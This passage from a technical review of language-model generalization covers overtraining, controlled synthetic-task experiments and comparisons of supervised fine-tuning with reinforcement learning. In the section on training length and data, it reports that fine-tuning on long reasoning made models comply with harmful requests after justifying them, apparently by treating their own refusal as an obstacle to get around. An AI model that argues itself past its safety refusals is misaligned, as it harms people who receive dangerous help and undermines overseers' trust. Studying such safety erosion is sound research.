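In their simplified mathematical model, the only errors that grow late in training are those that differ between models. The harm from too many epochs therefore comes from errors that averaging cancels. Errors due to the shared data remain however many models are averaged. Kim and colleagues' experiments fit this account, because the members of the best large ensembles trained for more epochs, with less weight decay, than the best single model. The ensembles performed better than that model even though each member was more overfitted.

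*q0* (2026) goes further, training for hundreds of epochs to produce a varied population of models from one corpus. It reports a validation loss that the baseline would need 12.9 times as much data to reach. Replacing random tokens in the repeated text also helps. In the Korean experiment, the smaller model still overfitted, but its loss rose by 1.58 instead of 2.83.

### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

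With enough fresh text, a model's validation loss keeps improving far beyond the compute-optimal ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but the model may become a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) called this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an Allen Institute model, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one from 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions, and overall did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

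A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have been trained long enough to show one. It was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions, and eventually this outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the idea with a standard approximation. If pretraining has nearly reached a minimum of its loss $L$ at weights $\theta$, and fine-tuning moves them by a small amount $\Delta$, then

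$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around $\theta$. The same change does more damage where the curve is sharper.

Watts and colleagues again found that sensitivity grew with pretraining, in 60-million-parameter models trained on up to 192 billion tokens. Three of them also co-wrote the original study, so this isn't an independent replication. They also gave a 1-billion-parameter model 50 billion tokens of additional training with a method that favours flatter minima. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it lost 31% less of its earlier ability than a model given the standard version of that training.

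The cause of this sensitivity is disputed. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, towards the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that this decay causes the sensitivity, rather than the number of tokens alone. In a 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when it fell, and forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

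Springer and colleagues note that their OLMo-1B checkpoints had different learning rates. In their small controlled runs, however, every model finished with a learning rate of zero, and sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens. Learning rate decay alone doesn't obviously explain that increase, although longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the practical implication by leaving out learning rate decay. Their models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters had validation losses 0.071 and 0.127 higher than the best models trained with decay, but scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on average after fine-tuning. These gains are small, but the 1-billion-parameter model also gained 0.7 points when trained on 2 trillion tokens.

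*EvoLM* (2025) reports that the benefit of more pretraining levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, including after RL, and that performance on some tasks might decline. All of these experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown. Some of these papers use "OOD" for any task other than the fine-tuning task. In those papers, a lower OOD score means the model lost an ability it had before fine-tuning, which is different from failing on something new.

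### Delayed generalization

In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI described small networks trained on small algorithmic tasks. The networks fitted their training examples but did badly on held-out ones for a long time, then abruptly began to do well on those too. They called this grokking. A common explanation is that a general procedure needs smaller weights than memorizing the examples, so weight decay favours it, but the general procedure takes longer to learn.

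The repeated-data experiments do not show this pattern. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, validation loss was lowest around epoch 16 and rose steadily for the rest of the run. Ordinary large-scale pretraining is also unlikely to show it, because a model that sees most text once never reaches the stage of having memorized its training set. A particular skill could still emerge late without visibly affecting the average loss, but grokking of a whole corpus remains undemonstrated at that scale. (Morris and colleagues also use the word, but for an improvement that came with larger datasets.)

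### What validation loss can miss

Validation loss is a reasonable guide to performance on familiar kinds of tests. Kim and colleagues chose their models by validation loss and only then ran three standard question-answering benchmarks. On these benchmarks, their best ensemble beat their best unregularized model by 9% on average.

Pretraining loss is a poorer guide to what happens after further training. Watts and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss could forget very different amounts during fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. The version that was best after pretraining was not always best after fine-tuning.

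Validation loss is least informative about new answers and tasks because rare cases barely affect the average. Kim and colleagues' validation set, for example, has about 4 million tokens, so if one token in a million depended on following a stated rule that contradicts the usual one, only about four tokens would test this ability.

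## Small models trained on data the experimenter fully controls

Nobody knows exactly which cases are missing from the data of a model pretrained on the web. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing a program that generates an entire corpus. They train a small network on it from random starting weights, then test the network on questions the program never produced. They can also change one property of the data, retrain, and attribute any difference in results to that change.

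### A model that solves the 15 puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, to solve the puzzle.

The network's vocabulary has 17 tokens: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the gap, and a full stop. Every sentence begins with 16 tokens that list the board square by square. Each move is then written as one token, the number of the tile that moves, which is enough because a tile can only slide into the gap. The full stop marks a solved board. For example, suppose tiles 1 to 14 are in place and 15 is in the bottom right corner with the gap on its left. The sentence lists 1 to 14, the gap, 15, another 15 for the single move, and the full stop.

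Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a fixed algorithm, and trained the network to predict the next token of these solutions. The network then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, 2,996 of them with exactly the algorithm's moves. It can't have recalled these boards from training, because there are over ten trillion possible boards and it had trained on about one in ten million.

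Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where the correct output was just a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. A test on random boards would almost never include one either, which is why the network could score 99.9%. The new boards were much easier than the old ones, so difficulty can't explain this failure, though it might in many other comparisons of old and new questions.

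Every training solution ends with the solved board, and the network had learned to write a full stop at that point. But it had never seen the solved board in the first sixteen tokens. The same board led to the right output at the end of a game and the wrong one at the start, so the network's choice must depend on more than the current board.

### Shortest routes on a new map

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a task that let them vary a problem's location and length separately. Each map is a grid of junctions with some links blocked, and each junction has its own token. The training map has 2,000 junctions. Three test maps have between 900 and 2,500 grid positions and share no junctions with the training map.

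They first trained an eight-layer transformer on 10 million random walks over all the maps, including the test maps, which taught it which junctions are connected. After this training, it always produced a valid route between two junctions but never the shortest one. They then fine-tuned it on shortest routes of at most 20 steps, all from the training map. Each question gives a start and an end, and the model answers with a series of compass directions, without writing out any reasoning first.

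*Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes a very similar experiment, compares testing on new maps to giving a map of Paris to someone who has learned to find short routes in New York. In Tong and colleagues' version, the network has already trained on random routes through the test maps before fine-tuning, so the experiment tests whether a skill learned on some maps carries over to others that were also in its training data.

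The network found a shortest route on the new maps more than 90% of the time, and it still averaged 94% when trained on only a fifth of the possible examples. To find out how, Tong and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the remaining distance to the target from the network's internal activity. On a map it had not trained on, the classifier picked the correct distance range out of ten up to 86% of the time. This suggests that the network represents the distance and chooses moves that reduce it, which would work on any map it has learned.

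### Longer routes

Success fell sharply on routes of more than 20 steps, on both the training map and new maps. This may be because a longer route is more likely to contain a part the network cannot solve. Or the network may be able to solve each part separately but not the whole route. To distinguish these explanations, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two pieces of at most 20 steps and also gave the network each piece as a separate question.

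| Result | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| A single piece correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both pieces correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, when both pieces are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

If $L$ means that the whole route is correct and $B$ that both pieces are, then

$$P(L)=P(L\mid B)\,P(B)+P(L,\text{ not }B)$$

The whole-route score, $P(L)$, fell by 24 points between the two groups of routes. If $P(L\mid B)$ had stayed at 81.1%, the score for 31–40 steps would have been about 71% instead of 53%. So about 18 of the 24 points come from routes whose pieces the network could solve separately. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the network applies a rule correctly over short stretches but becomes unreliable when it has to keep applying it.

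The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for its cause. When the researchers split a route, they give the network a correct midpoint that it would otherwise have to find. The two ends of a long route are also further apart than in any fine-tuning example, so even the first move is based on an unfamiliar distance. The network might therefore fail because it estimates distances beyond 20 steps poorly, rather than because errors build up along the route.

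The kinds of error also changed with route length. In a sample of failures on routes of 10 to 20 steps, 80% reached the target but took too long a route, and none crossed a blocked link. On routes of 40 to 50 steps, 49% of failures never reached the target and 6% made an impossible move. Accepting any valid route as correct raised the scores, but they still fell as routes got longer.

### What more data, reinforcement learning and extra attempts changed

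Tong and colleagues largely repaired the failure by adding routes of 32 and 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, which raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding 80-step routes made performance worse. The improvement shows that the network was large enough to handle 30 steps but had lacked suitable examples. It isn't evidence of extrapolation, because 30-step routes fall within the training range once the data includes 34-step routes.

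Coverage, the share of the training map's junctions that appear in the fine-tuning questions, was the most important property of the data for transfer to new maps. The researchers varied coverage separately from diversity, the number of destinations paired with each starting point, while keeping the total number of examples roughly fixed. With 4% coverage, raising diversity from its lowest to its highest level improved success on new maps from 8% to 29%. More diversity improved success from 47% to 91% when coverage was 32%. High coverage also partly made up for minimal diversity, with success reaching 78% when each starting point had a single destination.

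Training on more questions also helped more than training on more solutions to each question. With the same small number of training examples, the success rate was 94% with one solution per question and 82% with 32. The researchers checked this on a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using MathQA, a set of math word problems. They treated each combination of arithmetic operations as equivalent to a junction. On problems about profit and loss, the model scored 70% before fine-tuning, 72% after training on many solutions to few questions, and 82% after training on questions with many different combinations. The advantage of more combinations over more questions per combination was smaller in physics (77% against 74%) and absent in probability. These results support the researchers' advice about choosing data, but they don't test whether large models fail on longer problems, because the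 test questions came from the same categories as the training questions.

Reinforcement learning (RL) did not help with new maps or longer routes. Tong and colleagues started RL from various stages of supervised fine-tuning and rewarded the network only for producing a shortest route. RL never outperformed the best supervised model. Its advantage was that it remained stable for 20 epochs, while supervised training soon overfitted when they repeated the data. They suggest that RL helps most when a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check, and that finding a shortest route is nearly as easy as checking one. Their result may therefore be weak evidence about RL on mathematics or programming, and fine-tuning experiments on pretrained models give a more direct comparison.

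The researchers also sampled ten routes per question and kept the shortest. This raised success at every length, but scores still fell steeply as the routes got longer. The supervised model gained more than the RL model, whose best of ten was only about as good as the supervised model's single answer. RL may have made the model's attempts too similar for choosing among them to help much.

### Which rules extend

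Length generalization, the ability to succeed on inputs longer than those seen in training, depends heavily on the task. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reviews attempts to predict it. In one attempt, Zhou and colleagues wrote tasks as programs in RASP-L, a small programming language made of operations that a transformer can learn easily. Transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that can be written in this language, such as counting, though not always. The review also describes large improvements when models can use external tools to do part of the work outside the network.

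A model can also apply a rule to strings that differ from its training data in something other than length. In the artificial language of a's and b's, a prompt can break the rule that a's come first, but the model can still complete the string with equal numbers of a's and b's. Mészáros and colleagues call this rule extrapolation.

The completions from Mészáros and colleagues' transformer satisfied the counting rule on 66% of such prompts, compared with 38% for an LSTM and 15% for random guessing, even though the LSTM had a slightly lower test loss. When the researchers added an equal number of c's to the sequences, the transformer's success rate fell to 19%, though chance was only 0.3%. With nested brackets, it reached 98%, compared with 13% for chance. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the highest accuracy reached during training.

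They also followed the transformer as it learned. It first favoured all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed to those with equal numbers of each. We would expect this from a preference for simple rules, if putting letters in order is simpler than counting them. It also fits the broader finding from RASP-L that a rule generalizes better when the network can express it simply.

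### Written reasoning steps

The shortest-route network had to answer directly. A model that first writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) might do better on new problems, because each step can be familiar even if the whole problem is not. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch.

Their problems use two operations on strings of letters. The alphabet shift (A in the table) replaces each letter with the one 13 places later, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Rotation (R) moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each question names two operations to perform in order, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. The model was right 100% of the time on combinations from training.

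| Combinations in training | Combination in test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, AR, RA | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| AR, RA, RR | AA | 100% | 0.01% |
| AR | RA | 0% | 100% |
| RA | AR | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows arise because APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order, so a model that always performs the operations in the order it knows gets the right answer by the wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce patterns from training rather than reason, and that a plausible chain of thought is poor evidence that the method is sound.

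But the training data in the first two rows also did little to determine which rule the model should learn. In the first row, every training question that began with a rotation continued with the alphabet shift, so "after a rotation, shift the alphabet" fit the data as well as "perform the second operation named". The model's failure has the same form as counting a king as 10 because it was always worth 10. With a few dozen operations in many combinations, a model that ignored the second instruction would often have made errors in training.

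The models also learned the missing combinations quickly. Fine-tuning with a share of about 0.015% of the unseen data was generally enough. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that performance depends on similarity to the training data. The result is equally consistent with the models already being able to perform both operations and only having to learn when to do so.

Models trained only on four-letter strings also gave no exactly correct solutions for strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with a different number. To test format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Insertions hurt performance most, and changes to the string or the operations hurt it more than changes to the surrounding words. This last comparison is hard to interpret,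 because changing the name of an operation may change the problem itself.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound on test loss. Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. It also has the same weakness, because the distance is at its maximum whenever no test question could have occurred in training, and the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss. Tong and colleagues' new maps are also at the maximum distance from the fine-tuning data, yet their network succeeded on more than 90% of routes there. This distance therefore can't explain why one kind of new question is easy and another nearly impossible.

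### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues tried to show that their findings apply more widely. Models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly when trained from scratch, as did two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, after fine-tuning on the artificial problems. The failures are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to tiny networks. However, the larger models received the same narrow training. A pretrained model may have learned from this fine-tuning to ignore instructions it would otherwise have followed, so the test doesn't measure how well it would have reasoned about problems closer to its pretraining.

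In the shortest-route experiments, the same network almost always failed on new maps when its training data had narrower coverage, but usually succeeded when the coverage was wider. A large model's pretraining data covers far more tasks than any of these artificial corpora, with problems of many lengths and formats, so some failures that occur reliably in a small model might disappear in a large one. Tong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial settings leave out much of the complexity of natural language.

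Scale alone would not necessarily remove the kind of gap Bhatia found, though. A random sample ten times as large would probably have included a few boards within 20 moves of the solution, but almost certainly not the solved board itself. A web corpus is not a random sample of possible tasks. It probably has many easy examples that people bothered to write down, but it may lack others for reasons nobody has thought to check.

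Controlled training can show that a particular gap in the data causes a particular failure, as when including 1% of slightly longer routes in the training data restored success at 30 steps. It can also refute general claims, such as that transformers can succeed only on questions they have trained on. It can't show how often such gaps occur in a corpus of trillions of tokens, or whether a model trained on that corpus has learned a more general procedure that makes the gaps harmless.

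## Fine-tuning on one version of a task and testing on another

Researchers have less of this control in fine-tuning experiments, where they train a pretrained model further on one version of a task and test it on another. Early experiments used classifiers such as BERT. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models fine-tuned on MNLI, a standard set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, predicted that the second sentence followed whenever all its words appeared in the first. MNLI had 2,158 pairs that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT and three older models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. Adding 30,000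 HANS-like pairs to the training data largely fixed this. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. It scored 0% on passive sentences that do support the conclusion, probably because most of the passives it had trained on did not.

Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tried to rank models that look equally good in-domain using ten labelled examples from the new domain. Counting correct answers put a pair of models in the right order 82% to 91% of the time, on HANS and on a similar test for paraphrases. Scores based on how much each word influenced the model's answer did slightly better, at 87% to 91%, but only when the researchers designed them around a shortcut they already knew about. Ranking models by their confidence in their answers did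 no better than chance. Counting correct answers was much less reliable (61%) when the models had different architectures. Ten examples were this informative partly because HANS questions are built to expose a known shortcut. They would presumably reveal less about a chatbot, whose users can depart from the training data in many ways at once.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Since 2025 the debate has mostly been about whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes this kind of failure and reinforcement learning (RL) avoids it. Chu and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In their version of the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every test hand contained at least one of these cards.

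The second task was navigation through real streets. The model was given a route description with landmarks and information about its surroundings, and had to choose the next move. In training it used compass directions for turns, such as "northeast", but the test required relative directions, such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated which rule applied.

The SFT and RL runs used equal amounts of computation and started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. In the SFT runs, the model kept imitating expert answers. In the RL runs, it proposed an answer, a program checked it and returned the result, and the model could try again with its earlier attempts in view. The reward was 5 points for a correct card-game formula and between −1 and −3 for a failed attempt.

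| Test | Shared starting point | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text, relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, red suits after training on black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, new cities after training in New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

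RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the scores measure different things. In the card game, the score is how often the model finds a correct formula within five tries. For navigation with relative directions, it is the share of individual moves that match the expert's, which is much easier than finishing a route. If moves were independent, a model that got 45% of them right would complete a ten-move route about 0.03% of the time. With images and relative directions, neither method completed more than 1% of routes. The new-cities benchmark has only 18 routes. RL raised the number completed from 3 to 14, and SFT lowered it from 3 to 2.

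RL's gains under the new card values were also small, at 3 to 3.5 points. The collapse under SFT is more striking, especially on text navigation. The starting checkpoint got 80.8% of moves right with relative directions, so the extra training destroyed an ability the model already had. The command for moving forward was the same under both rules, so a model that merely kept using compass words for its turns should still have got the straight stretches right. That error alone doesn't seem to explain the collapse.

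The card results are harder to interpret. Training never required arithmetic with numbers above 10, so the test was harder as well as different. In the image version, SFT did badly even under the training rule. The researchers tried ten more combinations of settings, and none got SFT much above 30%. SFT's low score under the new rule is therefore weak evidence that it overfit to the old one.

Chu and colleagues attributed the drop to SFT itself rather than to the training examples. To check this, they repeated SFT on the text card game with more varied data, which included failed attempts and the checking program's replies. The score under the new values still fell. But face cards were worth 10 in all of these examples too, so the data varied the solutions without varying the card values, the only thing that would change in the test.

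Without any SFT first, RL failed to improve the model, which gave long, rambling answers that the checking program couldn't score. RL also failed to restore the accuracy of a checkpoint that had received too much SFT and got under 1% of moves right with relative directions. With the same amount of computation, RL's gain under the new card values rose from 0.5 points when the model had one try to 6 points when it had ten.

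Similar results have come from more practical tasks. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL consistently beat SFT at legal translation. It also cites work in which RL did better on unfamiliar data when classifying documents and answering medical questions, by 8 points on the medical questions.

### Testing whether the model lost the skill or ignored the instruction

Lin and colleagues reproduced the collapse and asked what the model had lost. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 positions from six-by-six grids with one box. Each example gave the correct next move as "up", "down", "left" or "right". Then they renamed the moves in the prompt, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and left the puzzles as they were.

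A score of zero here could mean that the model has forgotten how to play, or that it finds the right move but writes "up" instead of "1". To find out which, Lin and colleagues graded by the old rule, as they did in the card game. They call this setup a fake environment:

1. The prompt tells the model to use the new labels, so the correct way to move up is to write "1".
2. The model writes its move.
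3. The scorer disregards the prompt and accepts only the old labels, so it counts "up" as correct and "1" as wrong.

A model can do well in the fake environment only by playing correctly with the old labels, so it fails if it follows the instruction or can no longer play. Qwen, trained on answers without any reasoning, solved 98% of puzzles with the original labels, none with the new ones, and 93% in the fake environment, which shows that it had kept the skill but was ignoring the instruction.

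The share of the model's answers that used the permitted labels started high and fell quickly during fine-tuning, so the model could follow the instruction at first and then stopped. The researchers' explanation, as with the card game, is that the labels never changed in training, so the model learned to rely only on the parts of the prompt that varied.

If so, varying the labels should fix the problem. For each training example, Lin and colleagues picked four random words to stand for the four moves and stated their meanings in the prompt. They also tried adding a chain of thought. The table gives the share of puzzles Qwen solved. The three figures under "New labels" are for letters, numbers and arbitrary symbols.

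| Training | Original labels | New labels | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT, varied labels | 91% | 92%, 89%, 84% | 53% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100% | 73%, 80%, 22% | 53% | 57% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 97%, 98%, 100% | 74% | 58% | 40% | 0% |
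| RL | 90% | 76%, 69%, 55% | 34% | 36% | 10% | 0% |

Varied labels raised the scores under new labels from zero to between 84% and 92%, but didn't improve scores on harder puzzles and may have lowered them slightly. Chain of thought helped on puzzles with two boxes but, by itself, not on a larger grid. Combining the two gave the best scores on every test. This makes sense if the two changes address different problems. With varied labels, the model has to use the instruction to choose the right label, while written reasoning lets it plan several pushes ahead before choosing one.

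The card game results support a narrower conclusion than Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues found. After training with varied card values, Qwen solved about 70% of games in which face cards counted as 5 or 7. On the original test, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, varied training raised its accuracy only from 6% to 7%, while chain of thought alone raised it to 86%. Ignoring the prompt therefore can't fully explain the original result, because a model that follows the prompt still has to do arithmetic with larger numbers than it trained on.

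The study covers two tasks and two base models, and it leaves out navigation, where the original collapse was worst. RL is also a weak comparison in places, since Llama trained with it reached only 43% on Sokoban even with the original labels. The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

To produce the chain-of-thought examples, Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each task, then sampled its solutions and kept the correct ones. Their best SFT models were therefore trained to imitate a model that had learned the task through RL.

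### How long to train, and on what

A test can differ from training in subject as well as in labels. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked whether SFT on mathematics alone improves a model at other subjects. They used 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only solutions with correct answers. They fine-tuned several base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

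After one epoch, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, had gained little in programming and science, and was worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Meanwhile, the model's answers first became very long and kept returning to unproductive ideas, then became shorter and more accurate. Researchers who stopped training during the dip would have concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

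To find out whether the model needed more steps or more repetition, Ren and colleagues compared three schedules, each with 640 updates to the weights:

| Examples | Examples per update | Epochs | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% |

The last two schedules process the same number of examples, but eight passes over a small set worked better than one pass over a set eight times larger. In pretraining, by contrast, a repeated token is at best worth about as much as a fresh one. Repetition may help more here because a long solution contains much more than a model can learn in a single pass. The first schedule did best, but it also processed eight times as many examples as either of the others.

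Overfitting did eventually appear. Training for sixteen epochs with a falling learning rate did little harm. With a constant learning rate, some scores outside mathematics declined late in training. With a constant rate twice as high, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, and the answers grew longer again.

The choice of training examples mattered at least as much as the training schedule. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores after the default eight epochs on different data. MATH500 tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction following.

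| Fine-tuning data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, final solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

NuminaMath pairs the same math problems with human-written solutions, which are often short and sometimes skip steps. Training on it made the model worse at nearly everything, including mathematics. A researcher who used only this dataset could easily have concluded that SFT fails to generalize.

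In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game that started the dispute. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on Countdown raised the score on graduate-level science questions by 9 points. The training solutions contain no science, but they show a model trying an approach, checking it and going back. The paper suggests that these habits are what transfers.

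That is plausible, but the model may already have had these habits. Qwen3-14B's pretraining data could well have included a lot of written reasoning, in which case fine-tuning may mainly have taught it to reason at length before answering. The results for weaker models are consistent with this explanation. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or nothing from the same mathematics data and kept writing overlong answers. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started with much lower scores, and training on Countdown barely improved its performance on mathematics.

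Training on long reasoning also made all three models tested much more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the training data was only mathematics. Training on the final solutions alone reduced safety much less. The models often started with a warning, then justified answering, for example by calling the request educational. By the researchers' automated count, such rationalizations appeared in 6% of the base model's responses, 31% after training on final solutions, and 67% after training on long reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to work around obstacles and was treating its own refusal as one.

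Other studies have found the reverse of the dip and recovery. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites work by Jin and colleagues in which out-of-domain scores first rose and then fell. The survey suggests that the difference may come from the tasks. Lin and colleagues' experiments support this, because scores under new labels usually rose briefly before collapsing. Both patterns can occur because more training on constant labels strengthens a model's habit of ignoring them, while more training on good reasoning can improve its reasoning about other subjects.

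### Why reinforcement learning changes a model less

Face cards always counted as 10 in the original RL runs too, so the prompts were as repetitive as those in the SFT runs. Repetitive prompts therefore can't explain why only SFT led to a collapse. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation based on how far each method moves a model from its starting point.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and measured how much it forgot on unrelated tests. At the same level of skill on the new task, RL had cost the model almost none of its earlier abilities, and SFT had cost it a lot. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on the new task:

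$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This is zero if each answer $y$ has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. Its average over prompts $x$ accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

RL tends to keep the divergence small because the model learns from its own answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and incorrectly the other 30%. If training keeps only the correct answers, the model moves towards 86% A and 14% B, the same six-to-one ratio as before. SFT trains the model to imitate the examples it is given, so if they are all in style B, the model has to move nearly all its probability to an answer it rarely gave.

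A short calculation shows that keeping the ratio is the smallest possible change. Let $p$ be the original distribution of answers, $p(C)$ the probability of a correct one, and $p_C$ the distribution among correct answers only. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_C)+\log\frac{1}{p(C)}$$

The last term is fixed, and the one before it is zero only when $q=p_C$. In the example, the divergence is $\log(1/0.7)\approx 0.36$ for the six-to-one mixture and $\log(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$ for style B alone. (This is the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. In the image experiment, though, it predicted forgetting nearly as well, accounting for 93% of the variation.)

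Two further experiments suggest that the answers a model is trained on matter more than the training method. In the image experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions to test whether RL's advantage came from learning from the model's own answers or from penalizing wrong ones. A method that used only the model's own correct answers behaved like RL, while one that penalized wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT.

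Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of old abilities, which isn't obviously the same as failure under a new rule. But in the navigation and Sokoban experiments, the model could follow the new instructions before or early in fine-tuning and lost the ability later, which looks like forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested a related remedy, a penalty during SFT for moving the model away from its starting point. This helped under new labels, but less than varying the labels did, so distance from the original model is probably only part of the explanation.

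### Giving supervised fine-tuning as many attempts

In the most recent reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL usually has more data to learn from, because it generates several solutions to each problem, whereas SFT usually gets one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. RL with eight attempts per problem raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but not on the other tasks.

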